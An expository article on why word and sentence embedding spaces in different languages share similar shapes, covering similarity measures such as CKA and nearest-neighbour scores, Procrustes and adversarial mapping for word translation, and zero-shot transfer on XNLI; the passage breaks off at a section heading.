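# Similar embedding spaces across languages and zero-shot transfer

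## What it means for two languages to have similar embedding spaces

An embedding space is the space of vectors in which a language model represents words, parts of words or sentences. Each vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that can be pictured as the position of a point. Models learn these vectors through self-supervised training, in which they predict missing or following words in raw text, so nobody has to label the data. Since 2013, researchers have reported that models trained on different languages arrange their vectors in similar patterns. If the English points for *dog* and *cat* lie close together and far from *car*, the German points for *Hund*, *Katze* and *Auto* tend to be arranged the same way.

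This similarity is of interest largely because labelled examples are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. Engineers therefore often teach a model a task in English and then use it in a language where they have no labels, which is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Similar embedding spaces don't fully explain why this works, because two spaces can have the same shape but use different coordinates, and a classifier fitted in one will then fail in the other.

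### Learning vectors by predicting words

The simplest way to turn words into numbers is to represent each word as a very long list with a 1 in that word's own slot and 0 everywhere else. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these "one-hot" codes don't help compare words because any two of them lie exactly √2 apart, so *dog* is as far from *cat* as from *car*. Shorter vectors, of perhaps 500 or 1,000 numbers, can place similar words close together.

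To find those positions, a model infers which words are similar from the words that appear near them, an idea older than the models. *Natural Language Processing*, a university lecture course (Singh, 2024), traces it to the linguists Zellig Harris, who held that words occurring in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings, and Firth, who characterised a word by the company it keeps.

Skip-gram, one of the word2vec family of models, puts the idea to work. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, describe it as follows. The model goes through a text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ one word at a time and tries to predict the words up to $k$ places to either side. Training raises the average log probability of the words that really stand there:

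$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{-k\le j\le k,\ j\ne 0}\log p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t), \qquad p(a\mid b)=\frac{\exp(u_a^\top v_b)}{\sum_{l}\exp(u_l^\top v_b)}$$

Each word has two vectors, $v$ for when it is the middle word and $u$ for when it is a candidate neighbour. The product $u_a^\top v_b$ is large when the two vectors point the same way, so training raises the probability of *students* near *school* by turning $v_{school}$ towards $u_{students}$. The word *university* shares *students* and many other neighbours with *school*, so training turns $v_{university}$ towards many of the same $u$ vectors. As a result, $v_{school}$ and $v_{university}$ end up close together without any label marking the words as related.

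All the model has to go on is which words occur near which. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), a theoretical study, this is the starting point for predicting the shape of the space: the vectors follow from a table that records, for each pair of words, roughly

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The entry is positive when two words keep company more often than chance would have it. It is easy to see from this why two languages might produce similar spaces. If *Hund* goes with *bellen* about as often as *dog* goes with *bark*, and so on through the vocabulary, the two tables will be much alike, and so will the arrangements of points. How far real languages meet that condition is an empirical matter.

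The same formula also shows why the coordinates need not agree. Skip-gram's probabilities depend on the vectors only through the products $u^\top v$. Applying the same rotation to every vector in the model leaves these products unchanged, so the predictions and the value of the training objective also stay the same. Two training runs can therefore produce embedding spaces with the same shape but different orientations, even when both use English text.

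Mikolov and colleagues plotted the English words for the numbers one to five beside the Spanish ones, and did the same for a few animals. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions and rotated the plots by hand to bring out the resemblance. The arrangements looked alike, and the researchers went on to translate words by fitting a linear map between the spaces. They attributed the similarity to concepts that languages share because they are grounded in the real world, for instance that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog.

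### From one vector per word to one vector per layer

Word2vec gives each word a single, static vector, so *bank* has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in its embedding layer. It then passes these vectors through a stack of further layers, each of which adds information from other tokens in the passage to each token's vector. After a few layers, the *bank* beside a river and the *bank* that lends money have different vectors. A final prediction layer converts the vectors from the last of these layers into probabilities over the vocabulary.

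Two training tasks are common, and neither involves translation. In masked prediction, the model fills a gap using the words on both sides. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical recipe, in which 15% of the tokens are selected and the model is trained to recover the originals. Of these, 80% are replaced with a mask marker, 10% are swapped for random words, and 10% are left unchanged. In next-word prediction, which most large language models use, the model predicts each token from the text before it.

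A transformer therefore has no single embedding space. The models of Wu and colleagues had an embedding layer and eight layers above it, each with 768 numbers per token, so two languages could be compared at nine layers. The languages may be more similar at some layers than at others. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) also extract the vectors at every layer, including the embedding layer.

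A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so to compare them, researchers usually average each one's token vectors into a single sentence vector. For models that predict the next word, Zhou and colleagues also try an average that gives later tokens more weight, because only the later tokens' vectors are computed from most of the sentence.

### Same shape, different coordinates

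*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier writing often treated as one. *Geometric similarity* means that translations have matching distances and neighbours in the two spaces, whatever coordinates each space uses. One can measure it even between two models that have nothing in common. *Coordinate alignment* is stronger and requires the two languages to encode the same information along the same directions of one common space, so that a classifier fitted on the first language works on the second without refitting.

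A small example shows the difference. Let an English model place three words in a plane:

- *dog* at (1, 0)
- *cat* at (0.8, 0.6)
- *car* at (−1, 0)

A German model has the same three points rotated by 180 degrees, which reverses every sign: *Hund* is at (−1, 0), *Katze* at (−0.8, −0.6) and *Auto* at (1, 0). In both languages the dog is about 0.63 from the cat and 2 from the car, and the cat is about 1.90 from the car, so we can't distinguish the two models by the distances between their words.

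Suppose a classifier trained only on the English words labels a word as an animal if its first coordinate is positive. This rule is right about *dog*, *cat* and *car*, but it gets all three German words wrong, rejecting *Hund* and *Katze* and accepting *Auto*. Rotating the German points back by 180 degrees makes the same rule right about all three, without retraining.

The turn in this example is an orthogonal map, meaning a rotation or reflection, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. It preserves the shape of the space but can change a classifier's output. A linear classifier multiplies a vector $h$ by fixed weights $w$. After a rotation $R$ moves $h$ to $Rh$, the product becomes $w^\top Rh$, which generally differs from $w^\top h$. Restoring the original outputs requires either reversing the rotation of the points or applying the same rotation to the weights.

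Two models trained separately have no common coordinates. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) points out that comparing them requires either a transformation from one space to the other or a measure that does not depend on coordinates. A single model trained on both languages has one set of coordinates at each layer. This makes alignment possible but does not guarantee it, because the model could still represent English in one set of directions and German in another.

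The field's terminology is inconsistent. Many papers use "alignment" for any similarity between representations, including similarity of shape alone. "Topology" is used even more loosely. In mathematics it refers to properties that survive continuous stretching and bending, but in discussions of embeddings it usually means only which items lie nearest to which. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses more exact terms, with *relational structure* for the pattern of neighbours and *metric geometry* for the distances themselves. Moving *Auto* from (1, 0) to (5, 0) changes the metric geometry a great deal, since its distance from *Hund* grows from 2 to 6, but each word's nearest neighbour stays the same.

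### Scores for shape

Most of the experiments use two scores. Both require paired items, usually sentences and their translations, and compare the relations among items in one language with those in the other.

The first, centered kernel alignment or CKA, came into use for neural networks through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Put the vectors for $n$ English sentences in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those for their translations, in the same order, in the rows of $Y$. Subtract from each column its average. The linear version of the score is then

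$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks as if it compares English coordinates with German ones, but it has an equivalent reading that is easier to follow. The matrix $XX^\top$ is a table of how similar each English sentence is to every other English sentence, and $YY^\top$ is the same for German. The numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two tables. Dividing by the denominator turns this into the cosine of the angle between the tables, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

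CKA does not change under rotation, reflection or overall scaling, and centring removes any constant offset between the languages. In the example, $Y=-X$, so the numerator and denominator are both $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2$ and the score is exactly 1. Other linear maps, such as stretching only one direction, can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, having proved that a score unaffected by all invertible linear maps cannot be used to distinguish representations when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, as is common with neural networks.

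CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the points spread furthest. With *Auto* moved to (5, 0), the CKA between the English and German points is still 0.997. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that a network's width and depth can also inflate CKA scores. A common precaution is to recompute the score with the translations shuffled, so that each sentence has the wrong partner, and compare the two scores.

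The mutual nearest-neighbour score is simpler. For each item $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in language A, find those of its translation in language B, and count how many are the same items:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}^k_A(i)\cap \mathcal{N}^k_B(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}^k_A(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $N$ is the number of pairs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this as their main measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argued that very different kinds of networks are converging on one representation of the world. They had tried CKA and found only a weak trend. They justified the switch partly by arguing that CKA takes every pair of items into account, and the precise similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much.

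Like CKA, the score ignores rotation and scale. It also ignores the order of the neighbours, so {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} count as identical. It doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues for this reason that a high score doesn't prove a common geometry. Differences outside the nearest $k$ items don't affect the score either.

The score also depends on the size of the test. For unrelated spaces, Doshi and colleagues give an expected score of about $k/(N-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $N$ pairs, which is roughly 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score goes to 1 for any two spaces as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set. A score of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both $k$ and $N$.

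### Precision at 1

Precision at 1 tests translation directly. It is the share of words or sentences in one language whose nearest vector in the other language belongs to the correct translation. Some papers also report the more lenient precision at $k$, which *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding by Multilingual Neural Language Models* (2018) defines as how often the correct translation is among the $k$ best candidates.

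For words, the figure tends to understate how good a match is. Mikolov and colleagues accepted only the exact word in their test dictionary, so a good synonym counted as a mistake. They also reported precision at 5, because their method was good at producing several candidate translations for a word.

Precision at 1 measures distances between words in different languages, so unlike CKA and the neighbour score, it depends on the coordinates. In the example, the English word nearest to *Hund* is *car*, which has the same coordinates.

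| | German points as given | German points turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA with English | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision at 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| English rule for "animal" | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A high precision at 1 therefore means different things depending on whether the researchers aligned the vectors first. If they compared the vectors as one model produced them, a high score is evidence that the two languages' coordinates already agree. If they first fitted a rotation on known translations and then tested it on other words, a high score is evidence that the shapes of the two spaces match, with the rotation supplying the common coordinates.

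### Zero-shot transfer and the XNLI test

The usual test bed for transfer is *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), which was designed to measure sentence understanding in 15 languages, from French and German to Swahili and Urdu. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". A Russian premise about having done something for 85 years contradicts the hypothesis that the speakers have only just begun.

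Conneau and colleagues built the English part from 250 sentences from each of ten sources. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per answer. This gave 7,500 pairs split equally among the three answers, so guessing scores 33%. Professional translators then translated every pair into the other 14 languages, keeping the original labels. To check the labels, two bilingual annotators relabelled samples in English and French, without seeing the English originals of the French pairs. They agreed with the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so the labels seem to fit the French translations almost as well as the English originals.

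A transfer experiment of the kind Wu and colleagues ran goes like this:

1. Train a transformer on raw text in both languages, say English and French.
2. Add a small classifier on top. Theirs was a single linear layer that takes the vector of the first token and gives a score to each of the three answers.
3. Fine-tune the model and the classifier on labelled English pairs. English examples also decide settings such as the learning rate.
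4. Give the finished system French pairs, change nothing, and count the correct answers.

The French accuracy is the transfer result, which we compare with the English accuracy as an upper reference point and 33% as a lower one. Some researchers don't change the model itself in the third step. In *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) kept their sentence vectors fixed, trained only the classifier, and applied the same classifier to every language.

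"Zero-shot" means only that the model saw no labelled examples of the task in the target language. Artetxe and Schwenk trained their encoder on millions of sentences paired with their translations, which directly taught it which sentences correspond, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on separate text in each language. Both call the result zero-shot transfer, but a good score from the first kind of system is much weaker evidence that similarly shaped embedding spaces arise, or become aligned, without translated pairs.

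Transfer can work for the same reason as in the toy example. Conneau and colleagues observe that if an encoder places a French sentence close to its English translation, a classifier trained on English vectors can handle the French one without a translation system. If the French vectors have the right shape but lie along other directions, what the classifier learned from English no longer applies. It would rarely be wrong every time, as the animal rule is, because the half turn in a plane that defeats that rule is an extreme case. In a space of several hundred dimensions, an arbitrary rotation leaves the directions that mattered in English almost unrelated to the ones that matter in French, and accuracy should fall to around 33%.

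Scores moderately above 33% call for some caution, however, because certain words are strong clues to the answer. Conneau and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 53% on the English data behind the test using only one sentence of each pair. In all 15 languages, a translation of *no*, *not* or *never* is among the two strongest clues to a contradiction. A model could learn that shortcut in English, apply it in French, and score fairly well while making little use of how the sentences relate. The test is also made of translations, so it misses the cultural differences that make real systems perform worse when they move to a new language.

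Researchers can use these measures to study three questions, each of which needs different evidence. The first is whether the shapes match, which they can test even between models that share no parameters or training text. The second is what makes spaces with matching shapes also share coordinates. To study this, researchers change how a model trains, for example by removing the strings that both languages have in common or by mixing the languages within a sentence, and then check whether a classifier trained on one language still works on the other. The third is whether transfer follows, which they can determine only by measuring accuracy on a task in the second language.

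## Translating words by mapping one language's vectors onto another's

If two separately trained sets of word vectors have the same shape, a single map should move each word's vector in one language close to the vector of its translation, even for words that weren't used to find the map. Researchers have tested for similar shape this way since 2013, at first using a dictionary to help find the map and later without one.

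### A linear map fitted on a dictionary

Mikolov and colleagues trained vectors separately on 575 million words of English, 84 million of Spanish and 155 million of Czech. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language and looked up their translations with Google Translate. This gave pairs of vectors $(x_i, z_i)$, to which they fitted a matrix $W$ by least squares:

$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{5000} \lVert W x_i - z_i\rVert^2$$

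To translate a new word with vector $x$, they computed $Wx$ and chose the target word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to $Wx$. They tested this on the next 1,000 words by frequency.

From English to Spanish, precision at 1 was 33% and precision at 5 was 51%. The Spanish vocabulary had 107,000 entries, so guessing would almost never succeed. Similar spelling doesn't account for the result either. Choosing the Spanish word with the closest spelling gave a precision at 1 of only 13%, and the researchers had removed all words with capital letters, which excluded most names. From English to Czech, spelling gave 5% and the map gave 27%.

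With several billion words of news text, the English-Spanish figures rose to 53% and 75%. The paper's headline figure of almost 90% precision at 5 covers only 54% of the test words, because the researchers skipped any word for which $Wx$ had a cosine below 0.6 with every Spanish vector. Precision at 1 for the remaining words was 71%.

Many of the mistakes were words from the right region of the vector space, close in meaning to the correct translation. For *imperio* (empire), the map's three best candidates were *dictatorship*, *imperialism* and *tyranny*, and for *millas* (miles) the first was *kilometers*. Results were poorer for Vietnamese, at 10% from English and 24% into English. Mikolov and colleagues attributed the 10% partly to the many synonyms in their Vietnamese vocabulary.

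These results are good evidence of a linear relation between the languages' vector spaces. A linear relation is weaker than a shared shape, because an unrestricted $W$ can stretch some directions and flatten others. The best English-to-Spanish map on the smaller corpora went from 800 dimensions to 200, so it discarded at least 600 dimensions of the English space.

### Restricting the map to a rotation

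Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation* that the 2013 method measures closeness inconsistently. Skip-gram training uses dot products, the fitting of $W$ uses squared distance, and the search for a translation uses the cosine, which ignores length. They fixed this by giving every word vector length 1, which makes the three measures agree. The mapped vector $Wx$ must then also have length 1, so $W$ must be orthogonal, meaning a square matrix that preserves all lengths.

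With 300 dimensions in each language, the change raised English-Spanish precision at 1 from 30% to 39%. With 700 dimensions, the unrestricted map fell to 21%, while the orthogonal one reached 41%. The unrestricted map probably did worse because it had more freedom to fit chance patterns in the dictionary. But Xing and colleagues changed the vectors and the map together, so the gain can't be attributed to the restriction alone.

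Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, used a different argument to reach the same restriction, that $W$ must be orthogonal. The similarity between a source word $x$ and a target word $y$ is $y^\top W x$. This equals $x^\top W^\top y$, so the map from the target language back to the source must be $W^\top$. A word mapped to the target language and back should return to its starting point, so $W^\top W x = x$ for every $x$. Hence $W^\top W = I$, which means $W$ is orthogonal. They compare the situation to two cartographers who each draw England without a compass, so that their maps differ only by an unknown rotation. The argument shows that a consistent map must be orthogonal, but not that such a map exists between two real languages.

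The restriction makes the method much less sensitive to a bad dictionary. Smith and colleagues replaced their English-Italian dictionary with 47,074 strings that occur in both vocabularies, such as *London* and *DNA*. Words with the same spelling can differ in meaning, and the least-squares map scored 1% with these pairs. Their own method scored 40%, close to its 43% with a real dictionary. Part of its lead over the least-squares map comes from a better rule for choosing translations, but canonical correlation analysis, a related method that also ends in a rotation, scored 29% without that rule.

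### The Procrustes solution

Finding the best orthogonal map for a list of pairs is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Put the source vectors in the columns of $X$ and their translations, in the same order, in the columns of $Y$. The task is to minimise $\lVert QX-Y\rVert_F^2$ over all orthogonal $Q$. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert QX-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(QXY^\top)$$

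where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term has lost its $Q$ because $Q$ preserves lengths. Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the task is to make $\mathrm{tr}(QXY^\top)$ as large as possible.

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which splits it into an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers and a second orthogonal matrix. Write $YX^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$, with the numbers $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Then

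$$\mathrm{tr}(QXY^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(QV\Sigma U^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(U^\top QV\,\Sigma)=\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii},\qquad Z=U^\top QV$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is itself orthogonal, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every $Z_{ii}$ equals 1, that is, when $Z=I$. Solving for $Q$ gives

$$Q^\star=UV^\top$$

In the earlier example with *dog*, *cat* and *car*, every German vector is the English one with its signs reversed, so $YX^\top=-XX^\top$. The formula returns $Q^\star=-I$, the half turn that maps the English vectors onto the German ones.

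*Learning principled bilingual mappings of word embeddings while preserving monolingual invariance* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2016) also gave an exact method for finding the best linear map. The mapped vectors did as well as the originals on analogy questions within one language, as one would expect of a rotation.

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error that remains after a rotation, based on how closely the shapes of the two spaces agree. Let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square difference between the dot products of pairs of items in one space and the corresponding dot products in the other. In $D$ dimensions, the Procrustes solution leaves an average squared distance of at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$ between paired vectors, so the match is exact when $\delta$ is zero. With 300 dimensions, the factor $\sqrt{2D}$ is about 24.5. Unrelated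 vectors of length 1 typically have a squared distance of about 2, so the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is below roughly 0.08, although a rotation may do better than the bound.

Maystre and colleagues also tested rotations with classifiers that predict film genres. They trained the classifiers on one version of a recommender system's vectors, then applied them to later versions. Mapping the new vectors onto the old ones with an orthogonal matrix worked better than using an unrestricted linear map.

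The method requires a list of corresponding items and two spaces with the same number of dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the list can also come from the data themselves.

### Finding the map without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, started from two sets of 300-dimensional vectors, trained separately on Wikipedia in each language, and no list of translations. They found a first version of $W$ by adversarial training, which sets two models against each other. One is a small neural network, the discriminator, which receives a vector and estimates the probability that it is a mapped source word and not a target word. Its training minimises

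$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{source}\mid Wx_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(\text{target}\mid y_j)$$

The other model is $W$, which is trained to minimise the same expression with the labels *source* and *target* swapped. Training alternates between the two models, so as the discriminator gets better at telling the languages apart, $W$ changes to make them harder to tell apart. If the two clouds of points have the same irregular shape, the discriminator can only guess once one is laid over the other.

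The researchers showed the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words, because vectors for rare words are less reliable. After each update they also applied the correction

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta(WW^\top)W,\qquad \beta=0.01$$

which leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged and keeps $W$ close to one during training.

The overlay is rough at this stage but good enough to produce a synthetic dictionary. Conneau and colleagues took frequent words and kept a pair only if each word was the other's nearest neighbour across the languages. They then computed the Procrustes solution for these pairs. The improved map yields a better dictionary, so one can repeat the process, though further rounds usually added less than one percentage point. For English to Spanish, this refinement raised precision at 1 from 69.8% to 79.1%.

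The researchers had no known translations to check against, so they used average cosine similarity to decide when to stop training. They translated the 10,000 most frequent source words with the current map and averaged the cosine similarity between each word and its supposed translation. This average closely followed the true accuracy.

### Hubs and the CSLS score

In spaces with many dimensions, some vectors, known as hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many others, while some are nearest to none. Choosing the nearest target vector as the translation therefore matches many unrelated words to the same hub.

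Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, corrects for this by marking down words in crowded areas:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y)$$

Here $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine between the mapped source word and its $K$ nearest target words, and $r_S(y)$ is the average cosine between the target word and its $K$ nearest mapped source words. Conneau and colleagues used $K=10$ and found that $K=5$ and $K=50$ gave essentially the same results.

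Suppose that a mapped word has a cosine of 0.60 with its correct translation and 0.65 with a hub. The hub ranks first by cosine alone. Suppose also that $r_S$ is 0.40 for the correct word and 0.60 for the hub, which is close to many source words. The term $r_T(Wx)$ is the same for both candidates, so we can leave it out. The correct word then scores $1.20-0.40=0.80$ and the hub $1.30-0.60=0.70$. The term $r_T(Wx)$ matters when several source words are compared as matches for one target word, as in the search for mutual nearest neighbours.

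With a dictionary-based Procrustes map, CSLS raised precision at 1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for English-Spanish and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English-Esperanto. In *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure*, Wickramasinghe and de Silva (2025) found CSLS better than plain nearest-neighbour search in most cases, but it lowered the Sinhala-to-English score from 21.3% to 18.0%.

### Accuracy with and without a dictionary

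Conneau and colleagues compared their method with a Procrustes map fitted on 5,000 dictionary pairs. The table gives precision at 1, in per cent, for 1,500 test words, each with 200,000 possible answers. Both methods use the same Wikipedia vectors and CSLS.

| Language paired with English | From English, with dictionary | From English, without | Into English, with dictionary | Into English, without |
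|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 25.6 |

The dictionary makes almost no difference for Spanish, French and German. It helps with Russian and Chinese, but even without it the method finds the right Chinese word for about a third of the English words. Russian and Chinese don't share an alphabet with English, so the word pairs could not have come from matching strings.

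The best-known result is for English to Italian, where the method scored 66.2% without a dictionary. The best supervised method, the researchers' own Procrustes baseline, scored 63.7% with the same Wikipedia vectors. On older vectors, trained largely on web pages, the two methods scored 45.1% and 44.9%, and the method of Smith and colleagues had reached 43.1%. The choice of vectors therefore affected the scores far more than the use of a dictionary did.

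Conneau and colleagues suggest that their adversarial method did better partly because refinement could draw on more than 5,000 word pairs, so its advantage also doesn't show that a dictionary does harm. When Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, gave the dictionary-based map the same refinement, it slightly outperformed the adversarial method, by 82.4% to 81.7% for English to Spanish and 78.1% to 76.9% on another English-Italian test.

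For some languages the scores are low even with a dictionary. Wickramasinghe and de Silva list 20.4% from English to Sinhala and 16.7% from English to Tamil for Procrustes with CSLS. The scores may be low partly because the test counts a different inflected form of the right word as an error. Wickramasinghe and de Silva also found that in most cases mapped word vectors now do worse than multilingual models, or than the two combined.

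### Why success without a dictionary is stronger evidence

Once a dictionary has put 5,000 words in place, a new word can land near its translation because its neighbours do, even if the two clouds of word vectors are only loosely alike. Without a dictionary, only the shapes of the clouds can determine the rotation. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well and the translations would be no better than chance. If each were irregular in its own way, the best fit would pair the wrong words. Correct translations without a dictionary therefore indicate that the shapes match and are distinctive enough to identify individual words.

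Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) make this explicit in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*. If the English and Italian spaces had exactly the same shape, a table of the similarity between every two Italian words would be the English table with its rows and columns in a different order, and that reordering would be the dictionary. Real spaces match only approximately, but they write that without at least an approximate match, the task would be "hopeless".

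Trying every order is impossible, so the method sorted the numbers in each row from largest to smallest. This gave each word a profile that could be compared across languages without knowing which words the numbers referred to. The profile of *two* resembles that of the Italian *due* more than that of *cane* (dog). Matching words by their profiles produced a dictionary that was only 0.52% correct. Starting from this dictionary, the method alternated between fitting an orthogonal map and rebuilding the dictionary. At first, it randomly ignored many possible matches to avoid settling too early on a poor solution.

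The final English-Italian accuracy averaged 48.1% over ten runs, compared with 45.3% for the best earlier method that used 5,000 pairs. When the researchers started from a random dictionary, accuracy stayed near zero, so the method needed the faint signal in the profiles. It also reached 32.6% for English and Finnish, which belong to different language families, using vectors that didn't come from Wikipedia.

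Hoshen and Wolf also found the map without a discriminator. They took the 5,000 most frequent words in each language and kept only the 50 directions in which the vectors varied most. They then repeatedly matched each word to its nearest neighbour in the other language and refitted the map. They ran this procedure 500 times, each time starting from a slightly different version of the data. About 17% of runs succeeded for English and Spanish, and about 1% for English and Arabic. When they kept all 300 directions for English and Spanish, even the best run failed, which suggests that the two languages' vectors are more similar in broad layout than in detail.

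None of these methods relies entirely on the shape of the embedding spaces. Each starts with frequent words, which tend to cover the same things in both languages, so word frequency helps a little. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a search can miss a match that exists. Hoshen and Wolf's method worked for Farsi, where the adversarial method failed, and the reverse was true for Chinese.

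### Why the spaces would match

Hoshen and Wolf restate Mikolov and colleagues' shared-world explanation in statistical terms. They reason that if languages have similar expressive power and people use them to describe similar experiences, their words should be distributed similarly.

The route from statistics to shape is fairly well understood for simple word vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* builds on a result that expresses the vectors through the main patterns, or eigenvectors, of the table of word co-occurrences. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the value of pattern $\mu$ for word $i$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the strength of the pattern, then coordinate $\mu$ of the word's vector is

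$$\phi_\mu(i)\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

If the Spanish table were the English one with each word replaced by its translation, the strengths would be identical and the patterns would be the same, except for their signs and possible rotations among patterns of equal strength. The two sets of vectors would then differ only by an orthogonal map.

The co-occurrence tables of real languages differ in many entries, but the shape can stay much the same despite many such differences. When the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months still formed a circle, because many other words vary with the season and their co-occurrences with the months preserve the order. The study doesn't compare languages, but its result makes it easier to see how two languages with somewhat different statistics could end up with similar embedding spaces.

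Conneau and colleagues have more direct evidence that the choice of texts matters. They attributed most of the large gain from Wikipedia vectors to the change of corpus, since the newer training method accounted for only about two points. Wikipedia editions cover many of the same subjects, so their co-occurrence statistics are probably more alike than those of unrelated web pages. The researchers also aligned English with English. Two sets of vectors trained on the same corpus from different random starts matched perfectly, but sets trained on Wikipedia and on a newswire collection matched less well, especially for rare words. Both corpora are in English and describe the same world, so describing the same world isn't enough, and the texts also have to cover similar things in similar proportions.

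Whether a linear map exists at all is a separate question, which Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2022) address in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*. An analogy such as "king is to man as queen is to woman" corresponds to equal differences between vectors:

$$x_{king}-x_{man}\approx x_{queen}-x_{woman}$$

They prove that the true map $M$ from one language to the other is linear, apart from a constant shift, if and only if it preserves such equalities. One direction is immediate, because a linear map carries equal differences to equal differences. For the other, first move the origins so that $M(0)=0$. Since $(x+y)-y=x-0$, preserving analogies gives

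$$M(x+y)-M(y)=M(x)-M(0)$$

and therefore $M(x+y)=M(x)+M(y)$. Repeating the argument shows that $M(cx)=c\,M(x)$ for whole numbers and fractions, and, if $M$ is continuous, for every real number $c$. The proof treats the space as a continuum, whereas a vocabulary is a finite set of points with few exact analogies, so in practice one can expect the condition to hold only roughly.

To test it, Peng and colleagues collected five types of analogy in twelve languages and compared how well a linear map fitted each pair of languages with how well the analogies could be solved with their vectors. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.58 to 0.96. The measure of fit is rather weak, though, because each type had only about 30 word pairs. That is fewer words than the vectors had dimensions, so an unrestricted linear map can in principle fit almost anything.

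The condition helps explain where linear maps go wrong. Chinese nouns generally have no plural form, so the analogy between *child* and *children* and *machine* and *machines* has no counterpart in Chinese. In financial writing, red means a rise in China and Japan but a fall in the United States and Britain, so colour words also relate to other words differently.

Analogies may follow from co-occurrence. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a set of yes-or-no attributes that determine how often words occur together. Linear analogies follow from this model, and in real text they persist even after one removes all the word pairs that express the relation. If two languages divide up meaning by the same attributes, both should contain the same analogies, and a linear map should exist between their embedding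 spaces. That map need not be a rotation, because stretching a space along one direction preserves every analogy but changes distances and angles.

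## Tests of whether word vector spaces really have the same shape

Most successes in dictionary-free translation used vectors trained with the same algorithm on the same kind of text, usually Wikipedia. From 2018, several groups measured the shapes of word vector spaces more directly and looked for conditions under which the spaces stop matching.

### Nearest-neighbour graphs

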